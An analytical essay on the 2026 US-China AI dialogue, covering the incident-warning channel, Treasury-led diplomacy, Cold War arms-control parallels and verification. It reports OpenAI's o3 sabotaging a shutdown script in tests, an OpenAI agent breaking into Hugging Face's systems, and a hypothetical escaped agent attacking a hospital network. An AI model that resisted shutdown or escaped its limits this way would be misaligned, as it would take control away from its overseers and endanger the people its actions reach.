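Expectations were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quoted the consultant Paul Triolo, who thought the officials might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. In a Reuters preview carried by ThePrint, Scott Singer of Carnegie said the Chinese side worried that the United States did not regulate its most advanced models enough. American officials usually make that complaint about China.

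Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York four days before Trump received Xi. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentioned only issues "relating to AI". The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, and Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

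Bessent soon went further, telling CNBC that he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline, and that he hoped to discuss protocols covering the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). He also blamed OpenAI's management for the agent that had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and said the labs could slow down whenever they liked. In his view, developers are responsible for preventing such accidents, and governments only need to warn each other about them.

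On September 24 China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two men had held a first dialogue on AI. Its statement, reported in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, placed the meeting "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". That makes the New York meeting the first official AI exchange of Trump's second term, but AI was one item in the eighth round of trade talks, alongside tariffs and the extension of the truce.

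### Two texts for one agreement

The presidents did not sign anything on AI. As Xi's visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua then published the Chinese government's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), in which AI is the seventh item.

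| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
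| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The sentences match so closely that the two teams must have drafted them together and then changed the words they disagreed on. The largest difference is the name for the technology. The White House announced that Xi had accepted "super intelligence", but the Chinese government still used "AI" in its text of the agreement. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

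AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A Chinese lawyer who read the American wording that way could argue that the channel covers no existing system. Washington probably means something broader, since the Treasury uses "super intelligence system" for any AI system in its proposed investment rule. This difference in meaning would matter more in a treaty that imposed obligations on the two countries.

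Both governments also limited what the dialogue could become. Kratsios wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In Beijing, a reporter asked whether China had changed its position, since the new mechanism's narrow focus on safety and warnings looked more like the American approach. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to Washington (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)). These positions had divided the delegations in Geneva in 2024, but they did not prevent an agreement this time, because a warning line does not require either side to give up its position on who should write the rules.

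### What would set off the channel?

Neither government has published a threshold for using the channel. Days before the Shenzhen summit, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A Chinese official involved in the negotiations said the two sides had left the specifics for November because time was very short in September, as reported in Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster.

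The same commentary lists what the two sides still had to decide: which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government does not report. They would first need a shared scale of risks, because they could not agree on when to call if they disagreed about what counts as a serious loss of control.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how difficult this would be. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so officials in Washington might have treated the event as a domestic matter. But Chinese developers publish their models on the platform, and Chinese officials would have wanted to know whether the agent had touched them. OpenAI would first have had to tell someone in the government. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within fifteen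 days, but an agent can do its damage in hours. Yuyuan Tantian quotes a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who thinks the state could build trust with China sooner than the federal government could. A state office is still a poor substitute for a national warning line, because it does not gather its own intelligence and cannot speak for the military.

Washington and Moscow faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. The agreement relied on a physical event that few people could mistake, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

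The main use of such a line would be to prevent a false accusation. Suppose an agent escapes from an American laboratory and disables a hospital network in Chengdu. The attack might look to Beijing like the work of the National Security Agency. A prompt call saying that the agent had escaped could prevent retaliation, but a government that had attacked on purpose might make the same call. The caller would need to add proof, such as the agent's logs or the addresses of the machines it was using, and a company or an intelligence agency might refuse to release them.

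A line also works only if someone answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. Kelly and colleagues therefore emphasize regular contact before the first AI crisis. In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although a military commander might be the first to notice an AI-driven attack.

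### Shenzhen, November 19

At a gala in New York on November 10, Bessent said that he had begun a new round of AI dialogue with China on Trump's instructions, and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents (Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026)). The dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Bessent hoped the two countries would exchange practices for testing models, and said AI would be a focus of talks with China in Shenzhen (ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026)). Sharing testing practices would have been a first step towards technical work.

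Six days later the Commerce Department issued the chip rule. A supply-chain pact works more slowly than a licence rule because a rival loses suppliers and customers only gradually, as the partners buy more of their chips and equipment from one another. Xi met Trump despite both the pact and the rule.

Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He also said that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is". The two remarks are compatible if the guardrails are warnings and principles, but harder to reconcile if they would require American companies to do anything new, such as the pre-release testing that Bessent had put on the agenda.

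Bessent reported the most specific result on November 20, saying the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Xi's call to keep AI under human control is similar but does not mention military decisions.

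That is weaker backing than the nuclear statement had in 2024, when each government published the agreed sentence itself. But the subject is much wider, because military staffs make thousands of decisions with software every day, while decisions on nuclear weapons are rare.

The word "involvement" is vague. Many American warships carry Phalanx, a gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once a sailor has switched it to automatic. If switching it on counts as human involvement, neither country has to change anything, but if a person must approve each shot, the navy would lose the speed that makes the gun useful. The Pentagon's long-standing directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for Phalanx. In 2022 China proposed that governments ban only autonomous weapons that have several features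 at once, one of which is that no human can stop them once they start. Each government could therefore claim that its existing policy complies with Bessent's principle. The agreement may still have some value, since an officer who objects to a fully automatic system can now cite the president.

### Was the November exchange held?

No public account establishes that the promised exchange on AI took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the channel. He was on Trump's trip, and the presidents discussed AI, so the two governments may count the summit as that exchange. But neither is known to have announced a separate session or named its participants. On November 24, five days after the summit, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November.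 It argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

There is also no public sign that the incident channel is operating. Bessent described it on November 10 as under construction, and neither government has since announced that it is open or named the agencies that will run it. It could be operating quietly, since governments do not always publicize their hotlines. But a channel for warnings works only if people on both sides know it exists, including people at the companies whose models might cause an incident.

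### Why the Treasury leads

In 2024 the White House and the State Department led the American side. In 2026 the officials in charge of economic diplomacy took over in both countries, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for Washington and He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade with the United States, leading for Beijing. The simplest explanation is that the two men already had a working channel, and adding AI to their trade talks was easier than building a new forum.

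The alternatives in Washington were also weak. The State Department post that had helped run the Geneva talks no longer existed. The Wolf Amendment limits how the science adviser's office can work with China, and Kratsios, who heads the office, was warning against global governance. CAISI has the technical knowledge but little diplomatic standing.

The choice also suited Beijing. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing treated the AI dialogue in 2024 mainly as a way to stabilise relations, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington saw it as a specialised forum on security and technology. Under Bessent the American side has moved closer to the Chinese view. Some confusion remains in Beijing, where the commerce ministry places follow-up work under the trade talks and the foreign ministry refers to a separate government dialogue on AI.

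As the dialogue's sponsor, Bessent can get things done. He won the cabinet fight over the chip rule, and his department, Treasury, writes the restrictions on investment in China. If Beijing asked for an exemption so that American foundations could fund Chinese safety-testing companies, his staff could draft it, whereas a State Department official would have to ask Treasury to.

The arrangement also has drawbacks. If the trade truce fails, the AI talks could stop with it. The Treasury has deep expertise in sanctions and banking but does not test AI models, so it will need experts from CAISI or the intelligence agencies for anything beyond a phone line. He Lifeng's portfolio does not cover the Cyberspace Administration or the armed forces. Because Bessent leads both the talks and much of the pressure on China, Chinese officials may suspect that he is using one to serve the other. The 2024 dialogue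 ended when the people who ran it left office, and this one depends on even fewer people.

### How far the talks got

| Result | Step on the scale | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in May to open a dialogue | A promise of step 1 | |
| New York meeting, September 20 | Step 1, talks | A separate meeting on AI alone |
| Dialogue announced on September 26 | Step 1, talks | Confirmation of the November exchange |
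| Understanding on military AI, November 19 | Step 2, stated principles, but only by word of mouth | A written text |
| Incident channel | Step 3, a notice channel, on paper | A definition, staff and any known use |
| Exchange of testing practices | Step 4, shared technical work, as an American hope | Agreement to begin |

The US-China talks of 2026 produced nothing close to verified limits on AI. CBS News reported that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups for their potential to keep disputes from escalating.

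On one reading, institutions built for competition kept acting against the talks throughout the year. BIS reaffirmed the licence rule for subsidiaries two weeks after the Beijing summit, the Treasury proposed its investment ban four weeks after Xi's visit, and the chip rule came three days before Shenzhen. The chip rule also sets a threshold of 12 million TPP and a February deadline, while the incident channel has no definition of an incident. An experienced licensing agency can write a detailed rule quickly, and no equivalent agency exists for cooperation.

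Bessent pushed the chip rule past a reluctant Commerce Department while preparing for Shenzhen, and he had also raised the threat of sanctions over distillation, so these restrictions did not come from agencies acting out of habit. He seems to have seen no contradiction between them and the talks. In his November speech he said the two powers should show how competition can go together with responsible leadership.

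On the other reading, Bessent was right that competition and talks could run together without harm. Neither government is known to have cancelled an AI meeting over a restriction, and in September the two sides extended their trade truce. Keeping chips off the New York agenda probably helped, since in 2024 the Chinese delegation had used the Geneva meeting to complain about them. But the talks were a weak test, because the principle had no text and the channel had no threshold for its use, so neither government had to give anything up. The restrictions would matter more once the two sides tried to exchange unpublished tests or open their models to each other.

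The incident channel is the most useful case for choosing between the two readings because, apart from China's rule on software flaws, it avoids the legal obstacles that joint testing faces. If the channel opens while joint testing stalls over licences and access, the rules are probably the obstacle at the higher steps. If the channel does not open, the likelier causes are a shortage of staff, interest or trust. By early December, more than two months after the announcement, neither government had publicly named a person to call, so the second outcome looked possible.

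## Would the rivalry have limited cooperation anyway?

Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement on June 20, 1963, and opened the line ten weeks later, on August 30. By December 5, 2026, ten weeks after Washington and Beijing announced their AI incident channel, neither had said it was open. The Americans and Soviets had come close to nuclear war eight months before they signed, so hostility alone does not explain the slower start.

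Rules embedded in institutions are one possible reason the talks on AI have produced so little, but there are four others. The rivalry may be the real cause, with the institutions only reflecting it. Leaders may oppose binding rules at home as much as abroad. Scientists may not agree on enough for diplomats to negotiate over. Or neither side may be able to check that the other complies. More than one of these explanations may be true, but each would leave different evidence.

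### Cold War agreements under an embargo

If hostility sets the limit on cooperation, two rival powers should cooperate little whatever their rules. The Cold War is a long test of this. From 1950 until 1994, the United States and its allies ran CoCom, a forerunner of today's chip controls. This committee in Paris kept common lists of goods its members should not sell to communist countries. Washington and Moscow negotiated all their Cold War arms agreements while CoCom was operating.

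The hotline was the easiest of them. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The new line linked teleprinters by cable, and both governments enciphered their messages on a Norwegian machine that anyone could buy, so neither had to reveal its own codes. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading there were going to help the ship.

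An AI channel would be meant to prevent the same kind of misunderstanding. But Johnson knew where his aircraft were going, while an official may not learn that an AI agent has escaped unless a company reports it, and even then may not know what the agent will do next.

The American and Soviet navies reached their own agreement in May 1972. Their warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and in May 1967 Soviet ships collided with one American destroyer twice in two days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement bars captains from aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks and requires them to signal their intentions when manoeuvring nearby. It does not require either navy to give up ships or disclose their designs. Officers from both navies met regularly, away from the press, to review recent incidents, and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in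 1979.

In 1998 the United States and China signed an agreement on consultation at sea that was looser than the one Washington had with Moscow. Beijing cancelled meetings under it after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, whereas Moscow had mostly kept its naval talks separate from its other disputes with Washington. Beijing's habit of suspending military contact was not caused by American AI rules, and it could disrupt an AI channel too.

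The larger agreements limited the weapons themselves:

| Signed | Agreement | What both sides accepted | How they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Each side's own detectors |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on missiles | Limits on missile defences and a freeze on long-range missile launchers | Satellites, which neither side would obstruct |
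| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Destruction of 2,692 missiles | Inspectors on site, including at a missile plant in each country |
| 1991 | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty | Limits on warheads and on the missiles and bombers that carry them | Inspections and shared data from missile tests |

Western governments were still enforcing the embargo in those years. In 1987 the press revealed that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty that December.

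CoCom's lists covered machine tools and computers, while the treaties limited missiles, so negotiators could settle one without discussing the other. An agreement to limit AI, however, would probably count the same advanced chips that the United States withholds from China. Beijing would have to show inspectors chips that its companies had smuggled in or made to get around export restrictions, and Washington could use the information to tighten the controls. Export rules could therefore obstruct verified limits on AI in a way that CoCom never obstructed missile treaties. Licence records might help inspectors, though, since they show where legally sold chips went.

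Cooperation between weapons laboratories depended more on the state of the rivalry. American and Soviet laboratories did work together while their countries were still rivals. In the joint measurements of 1988, each side could lay a cable in a hole near the other's bomb and measure the size of the explosion by how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. But the much larger programme, in which American laboratories helped Russian ones guard and count their nuclear material, began only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia ended most of it in late 2014, the year it seized Crimea.

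Hotlines and weapons treaties are only a partial guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The two technologies are usually compared because both have civilian and military uses, give states power over one another and could cause global harm. But AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced a common view of the danger.

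### Britain and the American secrecy law of 1946

Lock-in is easier to recognise between allies, because rivalry is less likely to be what limits their cooperation. British scientists had helped to build the atomic bomb, and in September 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement when they debated the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, which Senator Brien McMahon had introduced mainly to put atomic energy under civilian control. During the debate, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and a section headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". The final act made almost everything about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and officials could not share weapons information even with Britain.

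Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. Congress loosened the law slightly in 1951 and 1954, but full exchange on weapons resumed only after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik in October 1957 and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. President Dwight Eisenhower signed an amendment allowing it on July 2, 1958, and the two governments signed a defence agreement the next day. The amendment made an exception for countries that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, which in practice meant Britain.

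Inertia was only part of the reason for the twelve-year wait. In January 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Britain who had worked on the American bomb, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, which wrecked talks on closer cooperation. Still, officials under both Truman and Eisenhower wanted to share more than the law allowed, and they had to persuade a congressional committee that defended the law.

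The Wolf Amendment is the nearest equivalent in US-China relations to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and it has stayed in force for more than a decade since Frank Wolf left Congress. Most AI controls are regulations rather than laws, and Trump has changed some of them within weeks. The government also controlled nearly all atomic knowledge in 1946, whereas companies and universities hold most knowledge of AI and publish much of it. Congress could still react to a theft or accident by making the most advanced models secret by law, and Britain's AI Security Institute might then lose access along with Beijing.

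### Joint research since 2019

Thousands of scientists choose their own co-authors, and published research needs no export licence. Their choices therefore show how much the rivalry and the rules affect people outside government.

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). But the partnership peaked in 2019, according to Zhang's (2026) analysis of data from 2000 to 2025, reported in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Zhang attributes the changing pattern increasingly to political intervention. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian defence think tank ASPI, gives the same peak year for 74 critical technologies. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter by 2025. ASPI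 attributes the decline to American security policies, above all the China Initiative of 2018 to 2022.

The size of the fall depends on the measure. ASPI calculates the intensity of collaboration between countries A and B as

I(A,B) = C(A,B) ÷ √(R(A) × R(B))

C(A,B) is the amount of joint work, adjusted for the number of authors from each country, and R is each country's total research output. Suppose that A produces 100 papers, B produces 400 and they share 20. The intensity is 20 ÷ √(100 × 400), or 0.10. If B's output grows to 900 and they still share 20, the intensity drops to 20 ÷ √(100 × 900), or 0.067. China's share of world research in these fields rose from 13% to nearly 40% between 2005 and 2025, so some of the measured fall comes from the growth in China's output. That growth can't explain all of it, because ASPI also found that the volume of joint work has fallen since 2019.

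*The Securitization of Science* (2026) gives more weight to China's growth. Between 2018 and 2022 the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields examined, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If controls on sensitive technology were the main cause, the share should have fallen more in engineering than in psychology. This is reasonable evidence against targeted controls as the main cause, but it does little to rule out visa refusals, investigations of academics or the pandemic, which affected researchers in every field.

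The separation may also be older than the security rules. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that the United States and China have been diverging in both collaboration and the exchange of ideas since the 2000s, long before Washington described AI as a contest. Most likely, policy sped up a separation that Chinese growth would have partly caused anyway.

In one case, a rule affected cooperation without any official deciding that it should. On March 23, 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, published a handbook that linked to a broad database of organisations under US sanctions. This would have barred papers from those organisations, including Chinese AI companies. Baptista reported for Reuters that the organisers had first said their California-based foundation had to follow American law. Four days later they apologised and blamed a misunderstanding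 with their lawyers. The restriction should have covered only a narrower list aimed at terrorists and drug traffickers.

The correction did not undo the damage. China's main association for scientists and engineers withdrew travel funding and stood by its decision not to count papers accepted at the 2026 conference when assessing scientists. A Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers for fear of seeming "politically incorrect". Chinese rules prolonged an episode that American caution had begun. A lawyer's mistake in San Diego should not have had this effect if the institutions only reflected the rivalry.

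Yaqi Li argues in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) that joint research on AI governance "intensified" under Trump while policy cooperation collapsed. Li says the research grew because private foundations pay for it and no government has to approve it. US-China climate cooperation, by contrast, depended on presidents and shrank when they lost interest.

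Li cites dialogues, glossaries and joint statements, but does not count joint papers or give a baseline from before 2025. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue held 12 rounds in the 64 months to February 2025 (about 2.3 a year) and two in the next 16 months (1.5 a year). The International Dialogues on AI Safety met three times in their first year and twice in the following 18 months. Those numbers are small, but they suggest that the dialogues continued without growing. Some activity was new, including a workshop at Fudan University in March 2026 and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. Counts of joint papers on AI safety would be a better test, but Bucknall and colleagues' published counts leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

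These contacts have survived, which limits the claim that building the security framing into institutions harms cooperation. Researchers can keep talking under strict controls as long as they exchange nothing that needs a licence and somebody outside government pays. But the cooperation that has lasted best has had the least influence on policy. Li also finds no mechanism for bringing the experts' definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency.

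### Leaders who oppose binding rules

If Washington's reluctance came from a dislike of regulation, the United States would also reject binding AI rules at home and with its allies, and its position would change with the president. The second Trump administration fits this well. It revoked Biden's order on safe AI and refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, which was not specifically about China. In September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Even the ten members of the network of AI safety institutes, most of them allies, have agreed on joint testing but not on any limits.

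This explanation fits the Biden administration less well. Biden's officials required safety reports from developers and wanted international standards, but they obtained only one meeting and one sentence on nuclear weapons from Beijing. China's government regulates its companies, mainly their chatbot output, and favours a role for the United Nations, but neither policy has led it to accept limits on China's most capable models.

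A dislike of binding rules also does not explain the slow progress on cooperation that doesn't require them. Daniel Castro argued in *China Daily*, according to a summary by ITIF, an American technology think tank, that the two countries can do joint safety research, report incidents and try to break each other's safeguards without shared laws. Trump agreed to an incident channel, so his objection to regulation can hardly have delayed it.

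### What the scientists agree on

The record suggests that a lack of science is not what limits cooperation. If it were, we would expect scientists to disagree with one another and to make early progress on the subjects they understand best. But more than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, and 29 nations, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Chinese and Western scientists had also agreed on their five red lines by 2024, while governments have moved more slowly.

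The hard part is turning a shared worry into a rule with a number in it. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an American group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script that was meant to shut it down. It did so in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. A ban on models that resist shutdown would have to specify which instructions to use, how many failures to tolerate, and whether an artificial test counts. The US Treasury has run into a similar problem with its investment rule. It now wants to drop the rule's computing thresholds because they no longer identify the advanced models.

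Nuclear negotiators worked with unfinished science too. In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 stations on land and ten ships could detect most nuclear tests. Within months, new American measurements showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Negotiators argued for years about how many inspections a year were needed to settle doubtful cases. By early 1963 Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three, so the two governments banned the tests that both could detect from a distance and left out underground tests.

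A similar agreement on AI would cover the few dangers that both sides can already test for, such as help with making known pathogens, and leave out loss of control for now. So the lack of settled science is a good explanation for why there is no broad treaty, but it doesn't explain well why there is no narrow deal.

### Checking compliance

Verification does not seem to be the main obstacle, because Washington and Beijing have not yet settled the easier matters. Neither is known to have proposed inspections, and the incident channel, which requires none, is still unfinished.

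Verification would still be hard if they got there. According to works that Hatz reviews, AI software is easy to hide, changes quickly and serves both civilian and military purposes. In one of them, Mauricio Baker studies nuclear inspections and concludes that the problems could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. But they give off no radiation for a detector to find, and counting them is of little use once someone has released a trained model's weights.

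Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run would have to notice if roughly 19,000 chips were missing from their count. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply that each H800 performed about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 85 million chip-hours, which 19,000 chips could supply in six months. Kessler thought Huawei could make about ten times that many chips in 2025, so errors in the factory records could easily hide 19,000.

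Nuclear inspectors face a version of this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency requires them to be able to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium, because that is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. The physics of plutonium does not change, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls every year, so governments would have to keep lowering their limit and counting more carefully.

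### The case for security institutions

Security officials made most of the Cold War agreements. Admirals drafted the rules for incidents at sea, and American and Soviet weapons scientists measured each other's bombs. They knew the dangers from their own work and could carry out their promises. The same may hold for AI, where Bessent can win approval in Washington for a channel with China more easily than an ethics committee could. A government that treats AI as a security matter also has a reason to protect model weights and to test whether models could help make biological weapons, and both reduce the danger to other countries.

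Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, go further and hold that national security is the most effective lens for AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt chaired the AI commission, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. In their view the lens covers three threats together: rival states, terrorists and AI that escapes control. Their plan combines the following measures:

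- Deterrence: each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that is close to dominance, by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.
- Nonproliferation: governments track advanced chips as they once tracked uranium, and protect model weights from theft.
- Competitiveness: each country makes its own chips and adopts AI in its army and economy.

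The main problem is deterrence. A radar can detect a missile launch, but a government would have to guess how close a rival laboratory was to a breakthrough, and a wrong guess could start a war. Copies of a model's weights might also survive an attack on a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about it in July 1963, without success, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Two presidents considered acting and neither did, so such a threat is a weak basis for a permanent system of deterrence.

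Other parts of the plan require more contact with Beijing than now exists. Hendrycks and colleagues want clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, and openness about data centres so that nobody strikes by mistake. They also argue that all states have an interest in keeping chips from terrorists. Treating AI as a security problem can therefore lead to cooperation. Unlike current policy, the plan treats China as a possible partner on some dangers as well as a threat.

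In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026) make three main arguments against limits on AI. First, the rule of law would make the United States comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China did. Second, China is behind, so it gains whenever everyone has to slow down. Third, verification is close to impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this third argument. They also complain that Trump's Action Plan mentions China only twice, which suggests they think the security framing has not gone nearly far enough.

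History partly supports the concern about cheating. Moscow ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention, and built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the ABM Treaty. But the convention had no inspectors, and American satellites found the radar in 1983. Under the INF Treaty, which provided for inspections, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Russia later broke that treaty with a new missile, after the inspections had ended in 2001. The pattern suggests that Moscow cheated where it expected to get away with it, which makes verification the main issue for AI.

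Dodge and Hochberg's point about the slower side gaining is strong against a general slowdown, including the kind Amodei proposed, but weak against a warning line or a published test for biological weapons, which would slow nobody. They also recommend denying China chips, cloud access and talent, and controlling even chips already in circulation. To control those chips, Washington would have to know where they are, which is some of the knowledge an inspector would need. Denial can work with less complete knowledge than inspection, but it still needs some, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe present enforcement as leaky. They cite independent estimates that the West's control of key inputs, such as chips and chipmaking tools, has a half-life of five to ten years. As that control fades, their policy would depend on the United States moving fast enough to stay ahead.

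### Does a lead give bargaining power?

Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to talk about guardrails because America was ahead, and supporters of the chip controls often argue that a lead will get China to negotiate on American terms. Their argument has some theoretical support. In one model that Hatz reviews, particular dangers arise when competitors are closely matched.

The nuclear record is mixed. In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and Moscow rejected its plan for international control as an attempt to preserve that monopoly. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, whose study Hatz discusses, argues that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*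 credits cooperation between the superpowers with holding the non-proliferation system together. CNA (2023), an American defence research organisation, advises negotiators to look for areas where neither side would gain much more than the other, such as nuclear safety, and to give up some short-term advantage for a longer-lasting agreement.

The INF Treaty is the best evidence for the other view, that an arms buildup can help bring about cooperation. In 1979 the NATO allies decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate over the Soviet missiles already aimed at it. The Soviets walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983, returned in 1985, and agreed in 1987 to scrap the whole class. Gorbachev also needed to cut military spending, so the American missiles weren't the only cause.

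Reagan got the INF Treaty by agreeing to destroy the missiles that gave him leverage. Washington has so far kept chips out of the AI talks, and when it loosened export controls on them, it asked for rare earths or a share of Nvidia's revenue. A lead in AI may well give the United States bargaining power over safety, but no American government is known to have offered to use it for that purpose.
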